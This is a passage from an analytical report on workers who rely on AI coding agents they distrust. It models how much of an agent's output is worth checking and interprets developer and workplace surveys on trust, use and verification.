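In practice she can also vary how long she checks. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search with diminishing returns. If an error is present, a check of V minutes finds it with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. In the notation used here, the best length for a check is κ × ln(pL/wκ) minutes, or zero if that is negative. The table applies this to the programmer, with κ set at 6.2 minutes so that ten minutes of checking still finds 80 percent of errors.

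| Situation (each row adds to the one above) | Ten-minute check or none | Best length if she can stop at any time | Chance of finding an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.10, time worth $60 an hour | $16 against $10: check | 7.3 minutes | 69% |
| Her time becomes worth $120 an hour | $16 against $20: skip | 3.0 minutes | 38% |
| p rises to 0.15 | $24 against $20: check | 5.5 minutes | 59% |
| Employer absorbs half the loss | $12 against $20: skip | 1.2 minutes | 17% |

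The length of the check depends only on the ratio of p × L to w, so doubling both her distrust and the value of her time leaves it unchanged. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether reluctant users check more or less than others, because that depends on how much pressure raises w compared with how much distrust raises p. The last row also shows a problem for surveys, because a programmer who skims each change for a minute can truthfully say she reviews all of them.

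Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, which checked figures in drafts written by another AI. When he told the reviewer that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of the drafts, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People may respond less sharply to a stated error rate, but they do seem to respond to incentives. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) found that participants accepted fewer wrong AI answers when accuracy paid more.

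Too much distrust usually does less harm than too little. In Lijo's model with κ at five minutes, a user who underestimates the agent's error rate by a factor of ten loses 33.5 minutes per task, including later losses from missed errors, while a user who overestimates it by the same factor loses only seven. Both figures assume the agent errs often enough to be worth checking, and they count the whole loss from an error, whoever bears it.

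### Whose loss counts, and who may work by hand

Employees rarely bear all the consequences of an error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it and accept the result unread. In the paper's main example, success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. Some workers then do best for themselves by accepting AI output unread, although the employer would be better off if they did the work by hand. These workers judge the AI accurately, but they tend to be poor at finding its errors, so checking gives them little in return for their time.

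In this model, distrust mainly leads to avoidance. When Huang and colleagues had workers put the AI's success rate at 60 percent instead of the true 65, more of them did the task by hand. That can be sensible when checking is a lot of work. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which concerns regulated firms, argues that an AI tool isn't worthwhile where checking its output costs nearly as much as making the decision oneself. A respondent in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) similarly complained that having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI.

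A tight deadline, like a usage mandate, can rule out working by hand. Huang and colleagues also ran their model with a limit on the worker's time. Some workers who would otherwise have avoided the AI no longer had time to do the task themselves. They were also poor at checking, so they delegated the work and accepted it unread. Pressure may therefore make existing users a little less careful and also turn people who would have avoided the agent into its least careful users.

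Huang and colleagues find that paying workers to check makes more of them do so, as long as the employer can tell whether a worker actually checked or just left the file open.

### Thirty changes a day

Agents make the problem harder because they produce so much. If the programmer's agent proposed 30 changes a day and each took ten minutes to check, checking them all would take five hours. These changes are separate edits, many of which may go into one finished contribution. Finished contributions are much rarer. LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) puts developers in its top band if they merge more than two a week.

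If she applies the rule to one change at a time, she should check all 30, since each check gains $16 and costs $10. But five hours of reading would displace most of her other work, starting with the least valuable and ending with jobs worth far more than $60 an hour. Her time therefore becomes more valuable as she reads, and at some point she should stop even if nobody is pressing her.

Real review queues have grown in a similar way. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that over a year at Meta, lines of code per change rose by 106 percent and changes per developer by 51 percent, which implies about three times as much code per developer. The share of changes that reviewers looked at within a day fell. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) points out that requiring people to read every line limits an agent's output to what people can read. It recommends matching the amount of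 review to the risk of the change.

The average loss of $200 may hide large differences between changes. Suppose five of the 30 changes affect what customers pay and would each lose $900 if wrong, while the other 25 would each lose only $60. Checking one of the five gains $72. Checking one of the others gains $4.80, which is less than the $10 it costs. By reading only the five, she gets three quarters of the benefit of checking everything in a sixth of the time. Those five checks are also worth doing in every situation in the table above, so pressure should remove the low-value checks first. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at one large software company. Developers there named directing reviewers' attention to the concerns that matter most as one of the most useful strategies.

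This method fails when the stakes are hard to see in advance. An agent asked to tidy some comments might also alter a rounding rule, and a programmer who chose which changes to review by their descriptions would skip that one.

**Sampling.** She can also check a few changes at random, regardless of their descriptions. Six a day would take an hour. If 10 percent of changes are faulty, the agent produces three bad ones a day and her sample catches one about every two days, so most errors still get through. Sampling is mainly useful for estimating p for this agent on this kind of work. General opinions about AI are a poor substitute. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents and found a fourfold spread in how often their changes mishandled passwords and other credentials. In popular projects, security warning signs were no more common in agents' changes than in people's.

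She can also use sampling to decide when to stop checking. At the original break-even of 6.25 percent, and with checks that find 80 percent of errors, she would need 59 clean checks in a row to be 95 percent confident that the agent was good enough to leave alone, which would take ten working days at six checks a day. If her time is worth twice as much, the break-even doubles and 29 clean checks are enough, so pressure also lowers the amount of evidence she needs before she stops. In Lijo's own example, where an error takes ten hours to undo, she would need 352 clean checks.

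Programmers also rely on automated tests, which are small programs that run the code and compare the result with the right answer. Suppose tests stop 60 percent of faulty changes before the programmer sees them. Of every 100 changes, ten are faulty; six of those fail the tests, and four are among the 94 that pass. A change that passes then has a 4.3 percent chance of being faulty, and reading it is no longer worthwhile. The remaining faults are also likely to be harder to spot, which lowers d.

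That reasoning depends on the tests being independent of the code. If the agent has misunderstood the refund policy and writes both the refund code and its tests, the code will pass the tests and still be wrong. The same problem arises when AI reviews the code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI code review, in which 47 percent said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code that those agents had written. Agents also don't always add tests. Among 230 merged agent changes in Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), the share that touched any tests ranged from 17.5 to 40.8 percent across five agents. That sample is small, and changes that touched no tests may still have passed existing ones.

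An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete a 20-step task without an error only 36 percent of the time. A user who checks only at the end must then find the step that went wrong, correct it and wait while the agent redoes the later steps. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model for timing the agent's pauses for confirmation to minimise total time. In a trial with 48 people and simulated agents, these pauses cut completion time by 13.54 percent compared with confirmation only at the end, and 81 percent of participants preferred them.

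Well-placed pauses therefore reduce the work of checking, which helps users under pressure most. However, Zhou and colleagues assume that once a user has confirmed a step, everything up to it is correct. A user with a quota might click through the pauses without looking and then search for the error in the wrong place.

### Other explanations for unread work

The rule describes a user who knows what she stands to lose and acts on that knowledge. At least four psychological accounts predict that users will behave differently, and these accounts matter because each calls for a different remedy.

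Automation complacency is the best studied, and Parasuraman and Manzey review the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Under the usual definition, which *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises, people are complacent when they monitor less often than some normative rate and this leads to failures. A drop in checking therefore counts as complacency only if it goes beyond what the person's beliefs and costs justify. Suppose the programmer's initial estimate of 10 percent rests on two errors in 20 changes. If she carefully checks 50 more changes and finds no errors, a sensible estimate is two in 70, or about 3 percent, and by the rule she should stop checking.

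Distrust might protect against complacency, but the evidence is weak. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a study in which people who trusted a system more monitored it less effectively, but the 1993 experiment described earlier suggests the opposite. The paper also cites work in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. Some apparent complacency may be deliberate. According to *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, people with a high workload often consciously decide to rely on imperfect automation, which is roughly what the rule recommends.

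Shifted responsibility is the thought "I was told to use it". If the employer really will take the blame, L is smaller and the rule already covers the case. The psychological claim is that a user feels less responsible even when the penalty for an error stays the same. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes a flight simulator study that gives this claim some indirect support. People normally perceive the time between their own action and its effect as shorter than it is, and researchers use this to measure how much people feel they caused the effect. In the simulator, the time seemed longer as more of the task was automated. But the participants were not using the automation under orders. An order could also make a user check more, if she resents it and looks for errors to prove her manager wrong.

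People check less well when they are tired. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies which found that people cannot sustain efficient attention for hours, as reading code for five hours would require. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has usually been right, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. If tiredness halves d, the gain from the programmer's check falls from $16 to $8, and she should stop and rest. If she doesn't notice that she is tired, she will keep reading and miss more errors.

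Resignation is the belief that checking will change nothing. A resigned user may be sure that the agent's work is full of errors and still approve it, because her manager ignored the last problem she reported or because the team will ship the change anyway. Distrust does not prevent resignation and may even increase it. The workers in Huang and colleagues' model who run out of time behave similarly, but they would check if they had more time and were better at checking.

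All these accounts can produce the same unread change, so a count of approvals can't separate them. The table gives an observation that would.

| Account | What a distrustful user would do under pressure | What would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| The checking rule | Read high-stakes changes and skip the rest | Checking rises when she bears more of the loss or gets paid time for review |
| Automation complacency | Start carefully, then check less after a run of good results | Checking falls further than her stated estimate of p can explain, and recovers when competing tasks go away |
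| Shifted responsibility | Check less because someone else chose the agent | With the same agent and penalties, people whose manager picked it check less than people who believe they picked it |
| Fatigue | Go on reading but miss more errors | Errors found per minute fall during the day and recover after a break |
| Resignation | Check little, even when stakes are high and time is free | Extra time has no effect, but the power to reject the agent's work does |

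People who choose an agent freely probably trust it more from the start, which could confound the test for shifted responsibility. Researchers could avoid this by letting half the participants choose between two secretly identical agents and assigning one to the rest.

Several of the tests also require measuring the user's own estimate of p more than once. But asking someone every hour how often the agent makes mistakes may remind her to look for them. Researchers could instead ask only a random half of the participants and compare how much the two halves check.

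## Surveys of use, distrust and pressure

Theory can explain how people might come to use an agent they distrust, but surveys are needed to estimate how many do. A good first source is the survey of people who write code that Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has run every year since 2011.

In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 84 percent of respondents used AI tools in their development work or planned to. 46 percent distrusted the accuracy of the output and 33 percent trusted it, including 3 percent who trusted it highly. The most common frustration, reported by 66 percent, was answers that were almost right. The company announced these results under the title *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025).

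The data did not support the word "reluctant", because none of the AI questions covered whether people would rather use AI less. The two headline figures also describe different groups. The 84 percent includes 5 percent who only planned to use AI, and many of those who answered the trust question did not use AI.

### How many programmers use AI and distrust it

The published percentages limit how many respondents could have both used AI and distrusted its accuracy. In 2025, 78.5 percent used AI at least occasionally, 21.5 percent did not, and 46 percent distrusted its accuracy. So between 24 and 46 percent of respondents used AI while distrusting its accuracy. The lower figure assumes that every non-user distrusted it, and the higher figure assumes that none did.

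Stack Overflow's later post *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that in the 2025 survey, 49 percent of daily users trusted AI, compared with 30 percent of weekly users. Daily users made up 47 percent of the sample and weekly users 18 percent, so about 36 percent of all respondents used AI at least weekly without saying they trusted it. Across the whole sample, 22 percent gave neither a trusting nor a distrusting answer. Even if all of them used AI at least weekly, at least 15 percent of respondents used it that often and actively distrusted its accuracy.

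For daily users alone, the same method gives a range of 2 to 24 percent of respondents, which is too wide to be very useful. An exact figure could be calculated, because Stack Overflow publishes each respondent's answers.

Going by the same numbers, only about one in eight respondents who used AI less than weekly or not at all trusted it. Distrust was therefore most common among people who used AI little, as one would expect if most of them were free to choose. There was a similar but weaker pattern by experience. Developers with more than ten years of work behind them were more likely than those with one to five years to highly distrust AI output (21 percent against 18 percent) and less likely to use AI daily (47 percent against 56 percent).

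A single survey can't show whether trust leads people to use AI more or use teaches them where it works. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) surveyed 171 users of coding agents and 65 non-users in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, and also found that trust rose with use, though not strongly. Worry about relying too much on the agent did not change with use, so familiarity seems to ease some doubts but not others.

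Stack Overflow came closest to counting distrustful daily users in February 2026, in a survey of almost 900 people that it designed with OpenAI, which sells coding agents. Lack of trust in the results was the main barrier to learning with AI for both groups of regular users, named by 38 percent of daily users and 47 percent of weekly users. But the question was about learning, where a wrong answer does a different kind of harm from a bug in a billing system. A daily user might distrust AI for learning and still be content to have it write code.

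### Why trust seemed to jump from 31 to 87 percent

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), published in October, seems to show a dramatic change of mind. The results page announces that more than 87 percent of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output, up from 31 percent the year before. (Stack Overflow has given the 2025 figure as 33, 31 and 29 percent in different places.)

Most of that jump could come from a change in the question. In 2025 people rated the accuracy of AI output on a scale that ran from high trust to high distrust. In 2026 they chose the statement that best described them:

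| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 respondents |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

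The 87 percent is the sum of the four answers that begin with "I trust it". A programmer might find that her agent is wrong one time in five and use it only where a test will expose the error. In 2025 she might well have said that she somewhat distrusted its accuracy. In 2026 she would naturally choose the first answer in the table, which counts her among those who trust AI, although neither her opinion nor the agent has changed.

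Grouping the same answers differently gives very different results. If trust means trusting AI for many tasks, whether or not they include important decisions, it is 23 percent, which would be a fall since 2025. Distrust is 29 percent if it includes people who trust AI only with low-risk tasks. I would not infer a trend in either direction from these two surveys.

The people who answered had changed as well. Fewer than half of the 30,903 people who took part in 2026 answered the trust question, and only half a percent of those chose the answer for people who were unsure or did not use AI tools. In 2025, more than a fifth of the sample were non-users. If non-users mostly skipped the question or never saw it, trust would have risen even with the old wording.

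Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) lists further breaks in the survey series. Stack Overflow reworded its question about use in 2026, and it stopped asking whether people were developers by profession. Every year, it recruits volunteers mainly through its own website, blog and email list. That could tilt the sample towards sceptics, because people who take their questions to an AI have less reason to visit the site. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64 percent of respondents reported visiting the site less for simple questions.

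Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the subject. It licenses its archive of human-written answers for use in AI, and it presented the distrust found in 2025 as support for its role as a source of human-verified knowledge. This interest is no reason to doubt the percentages, but it could affect how the headlines present them, so it helps to read the survey questions first.

### Conditional trust is not reluctance

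Nearly half of the 2026 respondents trust AI when they can easily verify its output. This is a sensible policy even for an enthusiast. Under the checking rule set out earlier, output is easy to verify when a check takes little time and finds most errors. The answer is therefore better evidence of how much effort checking takes than of how often respondents expect the agent to fail. It also doesn't establish that they check, since a respondent may trust a piece of code because she could verify it, and then never do so.

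Programmers' use of AI fits this reading. In 2026, 67 percent of those who developed with it used it to generate code in areas they already knew and 61 percent to find bugs, but only 20 percent used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. The year before, 76 percent had no plans to use AI for deployment and monitoring. People seem to hand over work where errors are easy to find and keep work where errors do more damage. This is the avoidance described earlier, and a programmer who is free to avoid the uses she objects to may not be a reluctant user at all.

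In 2026, 62 percent of respondents were favourable to using AI in their work and about 21 percent were unfavourable. Among daily users, 71 percent were favourable, and the other 29 percent included neutral and unsure users as well as unfavourable ones. Unfavourable daily users are more likely to be relying on AI reluctantly than distrustful ones, because disliking the use of a tool is closer to wanting to use it less. But a programmer may dislike AI because of its effect on her craft or job prospects and still think its code is excellent. She would be a reluctant user in the everyday sense, but without the distrust that gives a reason to check the code.

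### Agents spread faster than the plans to use them

Most of these questions cover every kind of AI tool, from a chat window to an agent that edits files by itself. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* reports a smaller survey of 1,100 people, from April 2026, on agents specifically. It found that 59 percent used agents at work, compared with 31 percent in the 2025 survey, and that the share using them daily rose from 14 to 37 percent.

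Concern about the accuracy of the information agents provide fell only slightly, from 87 percent of respondents in 2025 to 82 percent in April 2026. If the same people answered the questions about use and concern, at least 41 percent of the sample used agents despite this concern. But concern is weaker than distrust, since someone can worry about errors and still expect nearly all of the information to be accurate.

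The growth itself may partly reflect pressure. In 2025, 31 percent of respondents already used agents and another 17 percent planned to. If all of them had followed through, use would have reached 48 percent, but it reached 59 percent. This suggests that around a tenth of programmers took up agents within a year of having no plan to do so. They may have done so because agents got better or because someone pressured them. The comparison is rough, since the April sample was much smaller and included professionals other than developers.

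Stack Overflow sees the influence of management here. It notes that 50 percent of senior executives used agents daily, and suggests that daily use was lower among students and academic researchers partly because they lack the usual workplace productivity goals. This explanation fits researchers, 28 percent of whom used agents daily, better than students. The student figure was 38 percent, close to the 40 percent for full-stack developers, who write both the user interface and the code behind it. Students have no employer setting quotas, so either workplace goals add little or students feel other pressure, perhaps from each other or from the job market.

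In the same survey, 28 percent agreed that the time and effort of integrating agents outweighed the benefits. Respondents who agreed but used agents anyway would closely resemble the reluctant users this report is about. The survey may not have included any, however, because 41 percent of the sample did not use agents and everyone who agreed could have been among them.

### Employees in other occupations

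Programmers are unusual among workers because they have tools made for them and tests that catch some errors automatically. The broadest source on employees in general is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The University of Melbourne ran it independently, with funding from KPMG, a consultancy that sells advice on adopting and governing AI. The survey found that 58 percent of employees intentionally used AI at work at least every few months, and about a third used it weekly. It also found that 52 percent were willing to trust AI at work.

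The 52 percent is a share of all employees, many of whom used no AI, but Desmarais (2025), in *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job don't trust it*, reported it for Euronews as a finding about users. If 58 percent of employees use AI and 48 percent are not willing to trust it, then between 6 and 48 percent of employees are in both groups. That means the share of users who lack trust could be anywhere from about a tenth to more than four fifths. The headline could be about right, but the two averages don't establish it. The 48 percent also includes people who were unsure, which is different from expecting the tool to fail.

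Whether distrust gives people a reason to check AI output also depends on what they distrust. Gillespie and colleagues found that people were more sceptical about the safety, security and ethics of AI than about its technical ability to give helpful output. An accountant who won't paste her client's data into a chatbot because she fears a leak has no particular reason to recalculate the totals it gives her. Much of the distrust in this survey may therefore be unrelated to checking. The 2025 Stack Overflow question is directly relevant because it was about accuracy.

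Gillespie and colleagues also modelled what predicts how often employees use AI when their organisations have adopted it. Skill and knowledge in using AI had the largest coefficient, 0.46. The coefficient for organisational support, meaning a strategy, a favourable culture and help with learning, was 0.23, and for trust it was only 0.05. This casts doubt on the Cisco executive's claim, quoted earlier, that people who don't trust AI won't use it.

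Pressure is one possible explanation, since trust should stop predicting use once people no longer choose freely. The measure of support included whether the organisation encourages people to use AI and recognises efforts to integrate it, and a worker might call some of that pressure. Another possible explanation is that the coefficient shows the effect of trust after the model has accounted for skill and for the benefits people get from AI, and trust may depend on both. In the raw figures, trust and use went together. In information technology and finance, between 72 and 85 percent of employees used AI and 62 to 67 percent trusted it. In health care, fewer than half used it and fewer than half trusted it.

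Kemp (2026), in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, reports a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 American employees. Half used AI in their job at least a few times a year, 28 percent used it a few times a week or more, and 13 percent used it daily. By the third quarter, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), the share using AI at least a few times a year had risen to 53 percent and the share using it daily to 16 percent.

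These figures limit how common reluctant reliance on AI can be outside software. Someone who uses a chatbot three times a year hardly relies on it, even if she resents it. If reliance means daily use, at most 16 percent of American employees rely on AI reluctantly, and most daily users are probably not reluctant. In organisations that had adopted AI, 65 percent of employees said it had improved their productivity, and fewer than one in ten reported a negative effect.

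### Asking about pressure

Gillespie and colleagues found that half of the employees they surveyed worried about being left behind if they did not use AI. The question is a reasonable measure of the competitive pressure workers feel, although it does not specify whom they might fall behind.

People who admire the tool can also fear being left behind. A translator who thinks AI is superb has good reason to worry about competing without it, perhaps more than one who thinks it is useless. Across countries, the fear was more common where trust was higher. In emerging economies 56 percent of employees had this fear, compared with 42 percent in advanced economies. People in emerging economies also used AI more at work (72 against 49 percent) and trusted it more in general (57 against 39 percent). Averages for groups of countries can't show what holds for individuals, but these don't support the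 idea that the people who feel the pressure are mainly those who distrust AI.

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that a sense of pressure may make uncritical use worse, on the basis that both were common in their survey. The predictors they report for critical engagement with AI don't include the fear of being left behind.

The survey best suited to linking pressure, trust, reliance and checking comes from DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that studies how software teams work. Google sells AI coding tools, so it has an interest in their adoption. *How are developers using AI?* (Salva, 2025) reports that the 2025 survey covered nearly 5,000 technology professionals. DORA's *Survey Questions* shows that respondents were asked to what extent they felt that using AI at work was mandatory, with five answers from "not at all" to "extremely". They were also asked how much they had trusted the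 quality of AI output in the last three months, how much they had relied on AI, and how much effort they put into critically evaluating its responses for accuracy.

Those four questions measure pressure, distrust, reliance and checking in the same people. The measurements are weak by the standards set earlier because they are all self-reports. Even so, we would learn more about reluctant users from one table of effort spent on checking, split by trust and by the sense of compulsion, than from all the headline percentages in this section. DORA used the answers in its 2025 analysis, but the headline results cover adoption and trust and omit the mandate question.

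TechTarget (2025) reports that 90 percent of respondents used AI and that 30 percent trusted it "a little" or "not at all". Since only 10 percent were non-users, between 20 and 30 percent of the sample used AI and had little or no trust in it. This range is much narrower than the other surveys allow because almost everyone in the sample used AI.

TechTarget's comparison with 2024 has the same problem as Stack Overflow's jump. The share with little or no trust fell from 39.2 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, but the share with some trust also fell, from 87.9 percent to 70 percent. The two 2024 figures add up to 127 percent, probably because people who trusted AI "a little" were counted in both. If distrust means little or no trust in both years, it fell among these professionals.

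Pressure may also distort the surveys. In October 2026 Visier, which sells software for analysing a company's workforce, reported that 48 percent of 1,000 US employees had exaggerated their AI use or expertise. Visier benefits if employers conclude that they need better data than their staff's own word. The figure also combines people who overstate their skill, for example by claiming to be experts in a job interview, with people who hide that they avoided the agent, for example by telling a manager they used it on code they wrote by hand. Neither is gaming, which company logs can reveal better than a questionnaire.

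If people overstate their use of AI to a manager, some may also overstate it in a survey, particularly one their employer distributes. Reported use would then be too high, and the error would be largest where the pressure to use AI is strongest. The same people might also overstate their trust, so an employer's own survey is a poor way to find reluctant users.

Two other vendors, Writer and WalkMe, have surveyed workers about sabotaging and avoiding AI. Writer sells AI agents to businesses, and WalkMe sells software that guides employees through their employer's applications, so both can present staff resistance as a problem their products solve. If many workers avoid AI, there are fewer reluctant users than a mandate would suggest, and those who remain either couldn't avoid it or didn't mind it enough to try.

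### How large the reluctant group could be

The surveys put some limits on the share of users who distrust the tool:

| Survey | Who counts as a user | What counts as distrust | Share of users who distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | Daily | Distrusts the accuracy of AI output | 5 to 51% |
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | At least weekly | The same | 23 to 56% |
| DORA, 2025 | Any use | Trusts output "a little" or "not at all" | 22 to 33% |
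| Stack Overflow, 2026 | Nearly all who answered | No trust for most work tasks | About 12% |
| Stack Overflow, 2026 | The same | As above, or trust for low-risk tasks only | About 29% |
| Gillespie and colleagues, 2025 | At least every few months | Not willing to trust AI at work | 10 to 83% |

The ranges are the widest the published percentages allow, and the true figures are probably not near either end. Among people who work in software, a fair guess seems to be that between a fifth and a third of regular users distrust AI. The share could be lower for daily users, who trust AI more, and lower still if only the strictest answer counts as distrust.

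It is much harder to say how many of these distrustful users would cut back if the pressure went away, since many people use things they distrust because it suits them. A programmer may expect half of an agent's suggestions to be wrong and still find it worth asking, because she loses only ten seconds on a bad one. For a sense of scale, half of the employees in the study by Gillespie and colleagues feared being left behind, and about 20 percent of the parents described earlier who would have preferred a ban mentioned falling behind.

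If between a fifth and a half of distrustful users use AI because of pressure, these reluctant users would make up about 4 to 17 percent of regular users. In early 2026, 28 percent of American employees used AI at least a few times a week, so reluctant users would be between 1 and 5 percent of employees, or a few million people. These are guesses, and the weakest is the share of distrustful users who use AI because of pressure. The parents were not employees, and the employees who feared being left behind were not selected for distrust. The share could be well above half, since people who use a tool they distrust must have some reason, and pressure is an obvious candidate.

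The estimate also assumes that everyone else shares programmers' attitudes, which could make it too high or too low. Programmers might be more distrustful than a clerk whose summaries nobody rereads, because their tools' failures are hard to miss. But they are also better able to find uses where failure does little harm. Most of the trust figures are from 2025, and agents have since improved and spread quickly. The improvement should reduce distrust, while the spread may bring in people who would have preferred not to use them.

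Pollsters could replace most of this arithmetic with one more question. After asking people how often they use AI and how often they expect it to be wrong, pollsters could ask how much they would use it if their employer didn't mind either way and their colleagues and competitors weren't using it. The two conditions would need separate answers, because an employer can withdraw a mandate but can't remove competitive pressure. Answers to hypothetical questions are unreliable, and some people would overstate their willingness to work without AI. But the answers would still be an improvement, because no survey described here asked anything similar.

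## What users say about how they check

In October 2025 Sonar, a company that sells software for checking code, surveyed 1,149 developers who had used AI at work in the past year. Its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) says that 96 percent of them did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 percent said they always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's history). Sonar links the lack of checking to the rush to ship features. If that is right, many developers resemble the programmer who approves nine files unread, though the two percentages are weaker evidence of this than they seem.

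### What the 96 percent includes

Sonar asked developers how far they agreed that AI code is functionally correct, and 4 percent completely agreed. The other 96 percent include developers who somewhat agreed, which they might also say of a good colleague's code. The share who expected AI code to fail often must therefore be smaller than 96 percent.

The two figures also can't show whether distrustful developers check AI code more often. The 4 percent who fully trusted the code were about 46 people. Depending on how many of them always checked it, the rate among the other developers was between 46 and 50 percent. That is close to the overall 48 percent because this "distrustful" group is almost the whole sample. A more useful comparison would be between developers who agreed that AI code is correct and those who disagreed.

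Temporal's *State of Development 2026* (2026) found that 85.5 percent of 554 users of AI agents trusted or somewhat trusted the agents' output. Temporal, which sells software for running automated processes reliably, surveyed them in April and May 2026, and about two thirds were in the United States. A developer who somewhat trusts AI counts toward both Temporal's 85.5 percent and Sonar's 96 percent, so the two results are compatible even though Temporal's seems to show far more trust.

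In Temporal's survey, 41.1 percent of respondents had problems with agents at least once a day. At least a quarter of the sample must therefore have trusted the output to some degree while having daily problems. Some of those problems may not have involved wrong output, but people can clearly have this kind of trust and still expect faults, like the Stack Overflow respondents who trust what they can easily verify.

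Temporal also found little difference between how respondents used agents and how they wanted to use them, which suggests that few were reluctant. However, it surveyed only current users, 91 percent of whom said agents had improved their productivity. Some respondents may also have treated their quotas and competitors as fixed when they said how they wanted to use agents.

### What counts as a check

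Another 27 percent of Sonar's respondents somewhat agreed that they always checked AI code, which probably means that they usually did, and only 14 percent disagreed. Ninety-five percent put at least some effort into reviewing, testing and correcting AI output. ITPro, a technology news site, left out the word "always" and reported that fewer than half of developers review the code before committing it.

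Under the checking rule set out earlier, skipping some checks is sensible. In Sonar's survey, 88 percent said their team or company used AI for prototypes and experiments. A developer who reads every line that customers will depend on, but doesn't read a demo she will soon delete, can't say she always checks. Still, 58 percent said theirs used AI for business-critical or mission-critical services, so some of the unchecked code could do serious damage.

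Committing is also an early step in many projects. A programmer often commits code to her own working copy before automated tests and a colleague's review. Daws (2026), in *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually*, reports that manual checks still control what reaches the live system. Code that nobody checked before the commit may therefore still be checked before it reaches customers.

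Some developers may also run tests instead of reading the code. Sonar's statement about checking did not specify a method, so these developers could honestly agree or disagree with it. Seventy-five percent of respondents said their teams used AI to generate tests, and such tests can share the code's mistakes.

Some kinds of distrust may discourage checking. In Sonar's survey, 61 percent of respondents agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, and 38 percent said that reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's, while 27 percent said it takes less. If faults are hard to spot and reviewing takes more effort, a developer can expect many faults in an agent's code and still decide that a review would find too few of them to be worth the time.

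### How the question changes the answer

Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) describes a survey of more than 400 engineering professionals and students by the online calculator publisher Omni Calculator. Only 6 percent trusted AI results without hesitation, close to Sonar's 4 percent. But nearly nine in ten said they verified outputs before relying on them, almost twice Sonar's figure. Engineers may be more careful, or calculations may be easier to redo than code is to review. The wording may also explain some of the gap, because people can more easily agree that they verify outputs than that they always do.

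Gillespie and colleagues asked employees about lapses instead. According to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, 66 percent had used AI output in their work without evaluating it, and 56 percent had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The 66 percent includes anyone who had skipped the check even once, so the remaining 34 percent is the figure to compare with Sonar's 48 percent who always check. Desmarais restated the finding as a habit, writing that most employees "admit they don't fact-check its results before using it at work".

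Resume Now, which sells an AI tool for writing résumés, surveyed more than 1,000 employed Americans for its *AI Oversight Gap Report* and found that 35 percent rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it. *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports another Resume Now survey, in which 97 percent said they relied on their own judgement or that of colleagues and managers before turning to AI. The two results can be compatible, since a clerk may trust her own judgement over AI's and still send off an AI summary without reading it.

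| Survey | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Omni Calculator | Verifying outputs before relying on them | Nearly 90% do |
| Sonar | Always checking AI code before committing it | 48% completely agree, 27% somewhat agree |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Ever using AI output without evaluating it | 66% have |
| Resume Now | How often people review AI output before using it | 35% rarely or only occasionally |

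These surveys covered different people, so the wording of the questions does not explain all of the differences. But a journalist could use the table to write either that nearly everyone checks AI's work or that most people don't. In late October, Cawley (2026) wrote in *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'*, on the technology site TechRadar, that barely any workers were verifying what AI told them, a claim that nothing in the table supports.

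### Overstated diligence

People tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, especially when care is part of their job. When Sonar asked which skills would matter most to developers in the AI era, 47 percent of respondents chose reviewing and validating AI code, the most common answer. Developers who say they skip that review are therefore admitting that they neglect something their profession values.

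Users are therefore more believable when they admit to carelessness than when they say they are careful. The true share of developers who always check is probably below 48 percent, and the share of employees who have used AI output without evaluating it is probably above 66 percent. Some users may also underreport their checking, because people forget quick checks such as noticing that a total looks about right.

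How much users exaggerate their checking probably depends on who is asking. More than half of employees told Gillespie and colleagues that they had avoided revealing when they used AI and had presented AI-generated content as their own. Since they told university researchers something they had kept from others at work, they might also give their employer a more flattering account of how they check than they give researchers.

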